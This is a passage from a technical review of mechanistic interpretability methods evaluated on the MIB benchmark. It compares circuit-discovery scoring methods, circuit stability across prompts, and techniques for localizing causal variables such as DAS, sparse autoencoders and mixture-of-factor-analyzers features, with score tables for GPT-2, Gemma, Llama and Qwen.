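Here δ is the change in the activation, g is the gradient, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The method is named HVP after the Hessian-vector product Hδ, which takes one more backward pass and doesn't require computing the whole matrix. On the curve m(a) = 4a − a², EAP estimated an effect of 0 for the move from a = 2 to a = 0. At a = 2, g is 0 and H is −2. Since δ is −2, the corrected estimate is ½ × (−2) × 4 = −4, which is the exact effect.

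Real networks are not quadratic, and a single correction can overshoot. On IOI in Pythia-410M, one correction raised the error for the five most important attention heads from 22% to 47%. The multi-step version, MS-HVP, splits the change into smaller steps and corrects at each step. With five steps, the error fell to 18%.

The correction can change which components are included in a circuit. In GPT-2 small, one of the heads that detect the repeated name in IOI has the seventh-largest effect under exact patching. Attribution patching ranks it 27th, and a single correction moves it up to 12th.

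A large correction relative to EAP's estimate also suggests that the estimate may be wrong. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 for this ratio caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. Most of the components it flagged were false alarms, but a researcher can realistically check them.

On MIB, MS-HVP beats EAP-IG-inputs on both metrics in five of the six task-model pairs, and its mean CMD is 0.032, against 0.049 for EAP-IG-inputs. On IOI in Gemma, the two methods tie on CMD, but MS-HVP's CPR is only 2.15, against 3.29. This loss cancels most of MS-HVP's gains in CPR, leaving its mean at 1.90, against 1.85. EAP-IG-inputs may do better on Gemma because it changes activations throughout the model at once, which could help if many edges there can compensate for one another, but nobody has tested this.

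The table compares CPRs on the three pairs that all these methods cover.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, colour questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG with new edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
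| MS-HVP, five steps | 2.24 | 1.76 | 1.33 |

Small differences between the scores Arad and colleagues report mean little. They label all the scores as private-test results, but their rows for the older methods match MIB's public-test figures. The competition entries and the EAP-IG-inputs baseline may therefore have been scored on different prompts. A lead of 1.19 over 1.16, on a task with 50 test prompts, is not evidence that one method is better.

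The MS-HVP results also help explain why exact edge patching did so badly on Qwen. Both methods aim to measure the effect of patching one edge alone, yet exact patching has a CPR of 1.21 on IOI and 0.85 on the colour questions, well below MS-HVP. If isolated effects were the wrong thing to measure, MS-HVP should have done badly too. The more likely cause is the small number of prompts on which Mueller and colleagues could run exact patching.

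RelP takes less compute than EAP-IG or MS-HVP because it needs only one backward pass. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried it on MIB's Llama tasks in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. RelP computes the gradient as if most of the network were linear, holding the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each MLP block's gating at their values on the current prompt. Where two signals are multiplied, it halves the gradient to avoid counting their effect twice.

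Its mean CMD on Llama is 0.08, the same as plain EAP's and slightly better than the 0.10 of EAP-IG-inputs. It compares best with them on hard ARC, where it scores 0.15 against their 0.18 and 0.22. These figures are for the best of several variants, and Arora and colleagues don't report CPR, the metric on which EAP-IG-inputs has its real lead. Fixing the attention weights also has a drawback in principle, because an edge that matters only by changing which positions a head attends to gets no credit.

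### How much the circuits change

A circuit can score well and still mislead if another sample of prompts would have produced a different one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether EAP-IG has this problem in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B, on IOI, subject–verb agreement and year spans. They searched for circuits using 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset, newly generated datasets, and paraphrased prompts. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

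The mean index was 0.56 for bootstrap resamples, 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.56 means they share 72% of their edges, and 0.80 means 89%. The index was lower for resamples than for new data, possibly because a bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and contains only about 63% of the originals. The figure for paraphrases leaves out subject–verb agreement, so it is not strictly comparable.

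Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. The average circuit in their study does not meet that standard.

Part of the variation is real, since even under exact patching in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect varies between prompts by about half its mean. EAP's estimates vary more, often by more than the mean. Averaging removes most of this noise. Over 1,000 prompts, an edge whose standard deviation equals its mean has a standard error of about 3% of the mean. But if many edges have similar scores, small errors can change which ones are selected for the circuit.

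The researcher's settings can affect the circuit more than the data does. For year spans in the instruction-tuned Llama, one version of EAP-IG-inputs gave a circuit of 28 edges. Another version, which used the median score over prompts instead of the sum and counterfactual activations instead of average ones, gave a circuit of 10 edges. Their Jaccard index of 0.086 implies that the two circuits share only three edges. Each circuit's output differs from the full model's on about 20% of prompts, so faithfulness gives no reason to prefer either.

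These circuits are tiny, and some are poor. The same model's IOI circuits have 3 to 12 edges and disagree with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Instability is unsurprising in circuits that explain the model this badly. These results matter to anyone who wants a short list of edges to read, but they are weak evidence about MIB's ranking, because its scores depend mostly on far larger circuits.

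### A more stable score

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) trace some of the instability to the EAP-IG-inputs formula, which weights the gradient equally at every step, even if the activation hardly changes in some steps. Their method, CEAP (conductance-based EAP), multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation in that step and sums the products.

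Suppose the metric is a², and a rises from 0 to 1 in the first tenth of the path and then stays there, so the true effect is 1. The slope, 2a, averages 1 over the first tenth and is 2 for the rest, so EAP-IG-inputs gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9. CEAP gives no weight to the last nine tenths, where a does not change, and with enough steps its result is 1. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is the sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by their true effects, while EAP-IG may not. Arora and colleagues make the same criticism of EAP-IG-inputs.

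To test CEAP, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task and compared the resulting circuits in four GPT-2 and Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, with similar faithfulness. CEAP has no MIB scores yet, but it would be easy to add because it takes about as much compute as EAP-IG-inputs.

### Different wordings, different circuits

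Better scoring does not help if the model works differently on different prompts. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups according to their sentence template, and circuits overlapped heavily within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits for IOI and year spans also differed between templates.

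They conclude that it may be impossible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task, since people can phrase it in endless ways. Training models with sparse weights did not solve the problem. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks.

This seems to clash with the index of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrases, but they compared circuits from whole datasets. An average over many prompts can look stable even if it blends several mechanisms. To learn how the model handles one kind of sentence, it is safer to find a circuit for each template first and combine the circuits only if they overlap.

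*Beyond Patching* takes the opposite view and assumes that paraphrases share a common core. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, ranks components without counterfactual prompts. It averages the gradients of the model's weights over five paraphrases of each example, finds the main directions these averages share, and scores each attention head by how much it contributes to them. On GPT-2 small, its rankings do about as well as EAP-IG's, and for both methods the top ten heads on IOI all belong to the known circuit. The evaluation uses its own recovery score for heads, so the method can't yet be placed in MIB's ranking.

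### Faithfulness on single prompts

Even a circuit with good average faithfulness can score very badly on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues describe one prompt where faithfulness was within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1 for a circuit of 31 edges, but off by about 80 for a larger circuit. They argue that this variance is largely benign, because faithfulness is a ratio. If the full model's preference shifts by 0.01 between the two prompts and the circuit's shifts by 0.05, faithfulness is 5, although the shifts differ by only 0.04. In their data, the extreme ratios came mostly from prompts where the full model's shift, the denominator, was tiny, and on those prompts the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be small.

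The argument works for the extreme scores, and dividing the average effects instead of averaging the ratios avoids most of the problem. But Wu and colleagues also found that when the model's preference is weak, the important edges lose more of their effect than the minor ones. A circuit of fixed size then covers a smaller share of what the model is doing, so a circuit that explains the clear cases well may explain much less about prompts on which the model is nearly undecided.

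## Locating a single concept and the result on sparse autoencoders

A circuit shows which connections matter for a task, but not what information passes through them. MIB's second track, causal variable localization, compares methods for finding one piece of information inside a model's hidden vectors, such as whether an addition involves a carry.

The researcher first writes a small causal model, a hypothesis about the steps the language model takes to reach the answer. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues use the method children learn at school. This method adds the ones digits, sets a carry variable to 1 if their sum is above 9 and to 0 otherwise, and adds the carry to the tens digits. The researcher then picks one variable, here the carry, and looks for features of a hidden vector that play the same role in the language model.

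### Swapping one variable

An interchange intervention is activation patching restricted to those features. In MIB's example, the base input is 17 + 25 and the counterfactual is 30 + 47. The base has a carry of 1, because 7 + 5 = 12, and the counterfactual has a carry of 0. If the causal model computes 17 + 25 with the carry from the counterfactual, the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The ones digit is still 2, so the answer changes from 42 to 32.

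The researcher then makes the same change in the language model by running it on 30 + 47, storing the chosen features, and putting them into the run on 17 + 25. If the model now answers 32, the features acted as the carry should. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of input pairs on which the two models give the same answer after the swap. MIB excludes pairs with a prompt that the language model gets wrong without intervention.

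The pairs have to separate the variable from others that usually change with it. For multiple-choice questions, the causal model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the options in the base are labelled A to D, and the right option in the counterfactual is the second one, labelled Q. Swapping in the counterfactual's position should make the model answer B, while swapping in its letter should make the model answer Q.

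### Featurizers

A hidden vector holds many variables, so swapping all of it usually changes more than the one being studied. A featurizer rewrites the vector in new coordinates, called features, and can convert them back. The researcher swaps some of the features and leaves the rest at their base values.

The choice of coordinates matters even in two dimensions. Suppose a model stores one variable as the sum of two dimensions and another as their difference. The base vector is (3, 1), with sum 4 and difference 2, and the counterfactual vector is (1, 5), with sum 6 and difference −4. Swapping only the sum should give (4, 2), which has sum 6 and difference 2. But swapping the dimensions themselves can only give (1, 1), (3, 5) or (1, 5). The swap works only if the direction (1, 1) is one of the features.

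Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions. It starts from random orthogonal directions and trains them until swapping the vector's components along them produces the causal model's answers. Mueller and colleagues use 16 directions each for the carry and the answer position, and more for other variables.

They compare DAS with three sets of features that come from unsupervised methods or need no training at all:

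- the plain dimensions of the vector, which MIB calls neurons
- principal components, the orthogonal directions along which the activations vary most
- the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE)

For each set of features, desiderata-based masking (DBM) learns which ones to swap. The mask values start between 0 and 1, and training pushes them towards either 0 or 1 so that the swaps reproduce the causal model's answers. Because the selection procedure is the same, comparing SAE features with plain dimensions mainly tests the features. The simplest baseline, "full vector", swaps the entire vector.

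At each layer, Mueller and colleagues try a few token positions and keep the best one. They report the mean score over layers and the score of the best layer. The best layer's score is more useful to someone who only needs one place to intervene, but it can be misleading. Swapping the full vector at the last token of the last layer always transfers the answer letter, because that vector determines the model's next token.

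### Answer position and continent

Another task in this track comes from RAVEL, which tests whether a city's attributes can be separated. After the continent is swapped between Paris and Tokyo, the model should complete "Paris is on the continent of" with "Asia" but still give French as the language of Paris. In half the test pairs, the prompt is about an attribute other than the swapped one, so the answer should stay the same.

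A method can therefore score well above zero without finding anything. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) measured this baseline by swapping random subspaces with as many dimensions as DAS uses. The last row of the table gives their figures, and the other rows give MIB's. Each entry shows the mean over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Answer position, Gemma | Continent, Gemma | Carry, Gemma | Carry, Llama |
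|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 75 (85) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Plain dimensions | 63 (84) | 66 (71) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 52 (81) | 63 (70) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| SAE features | 51 (65) | 64 (72) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Full vector | 44 (77) | 48 (62) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
| Random subspace | 33 (33) | 61 (62) | 26 (26) | 26 (26) |

The answer positions are from the colour questions. Their floor is 33 because a third of the pairs change only the letters, so the answer should stay the same. The floor for the continent is 61, probably because half of the pairs ask about something else and some of the others use two cities on the same continent. On average, SAE features are only 3 points above the continent floor, plain dimensions 5 points, and DAS 14 points.

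DAS has a clear lead on both variables. Muratore and Mathis retrained it at one layer of Gemma with three random seeds and got an average of 91.7 on the answer position, close to MIB's best-layer score of 93. Their own method learns a subspace from the model's answers, without labelled counterfactual pairs. With a matched training budget, it did about as well as DAS at that layer, but it trailed DAS on all six RAVEL comparisons.

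A high score on one kind of prompt does not guarantee that the features work on others. Muratore and Mathis tested subspaces trained on questions with capital letters as labels on questions with other labels. The subspaces moved the answer to the right position every time with lowercase letters, but on only 45–49% of pairs when the base question had digits as labels, although the model answers 95% of such questions correctly. Therefore, none of these subspaces can be all that the model uses to answer questions with digit labels.

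The results on IOI are harder to interpret. The causal model predicts the logit difference in GPT-2 small from the position and identity of the repeated name. The score is the mean squared error of this prediction, so lower is better. For position, DAS and plain dimensions score almost the same, at 2.20 and 2.22. For identity, DAS has a published error of 2.08, but Muratore and Mathis got 2.93 when they reran it, which is worse than the 2.82 that Mueller and colleagues report for the full vector.

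### The missing carry

No method locates the carry convincingly. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as being at chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama. They think the two models differ because only Llama reads a multi-digit number as a single token. (The carry scores differ between versions of the MIB paper. The ones in the table are from the version that Muratore and Mathis could reproduce with the released code.)

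Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure. The models may not use a carry variable at all, or they may represent it in a non-linear way that none of these featurizers can isolate.

Even Llama's partial success probably comes from the tens digit of the answer rather than the carry. Half of the test pairs are designed so that only the carry changes, as with the base 17 + 75 and the counterfactual 11 + 71. Swapping the carry should change the answer from 92 to 82. But 82 is also the answer to 11 + 71, so a method that copies the tens digit of the answer gets this pair right without finding the carry. With the base 17 + 25 and the counterfactual 30 + 47, copying the tens digit would give 72 instead of the correct 32. On randomly chosen pairs like this one, Mueller and colleagues found that even DAS failed completely.

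A more lenient score makes the carry in Gemma look easier to find. At one layer, Muratore and Mathis's method scores 46% when the model has to write out the correct number, but 71% when the score only compares the sum with a carry and the sum without one. They conclude that the carry moves, but that the model then often writes a number that is neither of the two sums. But copying the tens digit could also explain this result. It would be right on the half of the pairs where only the carry changes and on about half of the rest, or about 75% overall.

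### What the SAE result covers

Mueller and colleagues tested SAE features on 16 combinations of model and variable. Averaged over layers, SAE features score lower than plain dimensions in all 16. At the best layer, they score higher in three, each by one point. On the project page, Mueller and colleagues name one of these as the exception to their result: the continent variable in Gemma, where SAE features score 72 and plain dimensions 71. With 1,000 test prompts, a one-point gap is within the margin of error.

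MIB used existing SAEs from two public collections, GemmaScope and LlamaScope. It did not test SAEs on Qwen or on IOI, and it did not search exhaustively for the best training settings for SAEs or the other methods. The result therefore covers only these SAEs under one selection procedure, and other SAEs might do better.

Another limit is that the swap leaves out the SAE's errors. An SAE reproduces a hidden vector only approximately, so the full vector is the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term. Mueller and colleagues swap SAE features but keep the error term from the base input. If that term encodes part of the answer position, that part keeps its old value even if the mask selects every feature. This could be one reason SAE features score only 65 at their best layer for the answer position in Gemma, while swapping the full vector scores 77.

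A lack of training data is a less likely explanation. The training set for the colour questions is small for choosing among thousands of features, but the easy ARC questions have more than 2,000 training prompts, and SAE features still trail plain dimensions there by a similar margin, 54 to 63, on answer position in Gemma.

MIB also tests only variables that a researcher has named in advance, so it can't measure whether SAEs can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, which is part of their appeal. For someone who already knows the variable and can construct counterfactual pairs, the results favour DAS, with a mask over plain dimensions as a simpler alternative.

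### Replies from steering

Mueller and colleagues note that their result agrees with AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora, Geiger and colleagues. AxBench tests steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its text includes a given concept. On this test, SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and prompting the model did best. The two results are not fully independent, since Geiger and Huang worked on both benchmarks.

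Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because it used poor labels for their features. They relabelled features in Gemma-2 9B by checking which ones were active on Stack Exchange posts with a given tag, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches among the features likely to affect the output. With these features, SAEs came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but remained behind prompting. Some of the gain may come from tuning the steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used one strength for all.

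Other work also finds that selecting features helps. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, a 2025 comparison of SAEs, reports that feature selection raised steering scores on all three models it covers. In *From Input to Output* (2026), filtering features by descriptions of what activates them and how they change the output raises the score by 23%.

These results weaken AxBench's case against SAEs more than they weaken MIB's. Poor labels can't explain the MIB scores, because the mask ignores labels and selects features by their effect on the model's answers. The tasks also differ. A feature can be good for steering if it makes the model talk about baseball, but an interchange intervention has to set a variable to a specific value without changing anything else.

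### Retests on localization

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) presents a closer challenge. Its method, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), divides the space of activations into regions and describes each activation by the centre of its region and its position along a few local directions. MFA learns these features without supervision, and DBM then selects among them, as it does for SAEs in MIB.

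MFA beats SAE features on all eight combinations that Shafran and colleagues tested, and beats plain dimensions on five. In Gemma, its best-layer score is 86 for the continent, slightly above DAS, and 80 for the answer position, well below the 92 they list for DAS. Region centres alone are enough for the continent, but without the local directions the score for the answer position drops to 39, not far above the floor of 33.

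So unsupervised features can beat plain dimensions on these tasks, and the weak SAE scores don't reflect a general limit of learning without labels. The comparison isn't entirely even, though, because Shafran and colleagues trained MFA on MIB's training data and scored it on the validation set, but copied the other methods' scores from MIB. Geiger is again an author of both papers.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with core parts left at random values scored about as well on RAVEL as fully trained ones. A good RAVEL score would therefore be weak evidence that an SAE had learned the model's own concepts in training. Tests of new SAEs on this task should include a randomised one as a control.

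### Non-linear featurizers

DAS can only find variables that lie along straight directions. In the 2025 competition built on MIB, one team entered two variants that relax this limit during training. One passes the features through a tanh function, which bends and caps large values, and the other adds a small neural network. Arad and colleagues report large gains on RAVEL. For the continent in Llama, the tanh variant scores 84 (89) and the network variant 83 (89), against 75 (83) for DAS. For the country, both variants score 70, against 58 for DAS.

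Arad and colleagues also cite an objection by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that a sufficiently expressive featurizer can find almost any variable, including ones the model does not use. Because the featurizer is trained on the answer each swap should produce, a flexible one may learn to compute the variable itself and write the result into the hidden vector. Accuracy would then be high even though the model had never represented the variable.

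The competition results don't settle whether the featurizer learned part of the RAVEL answers itself. The simpler tanh variant did as well as the network on RAVEL, so the gains did not require the most flexible featurizer. The tanh variant also did no better than DAS on the carry in Llama, scoring 53 to DAS's 54, so it can't produce just any variable it is trained to find. One possible control is to train the same featurizer on a variable that the model doesn't need for its task. If it scores well there too, its high score on the continent is weak evidence about the model.

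Linear methods are less exposed to this objection but have a related weakness. Muratore and Mathis cite work by Makelov and colleagues showing that swapping a subspace can change the output through a normally dormant pathway, while the feature the subspace is named after does nothing. High interchange accuracy therefore shows that researchers can control the answer through those directions, but they need a separate test to determine whether the model normally uses those directions to compute the answer.
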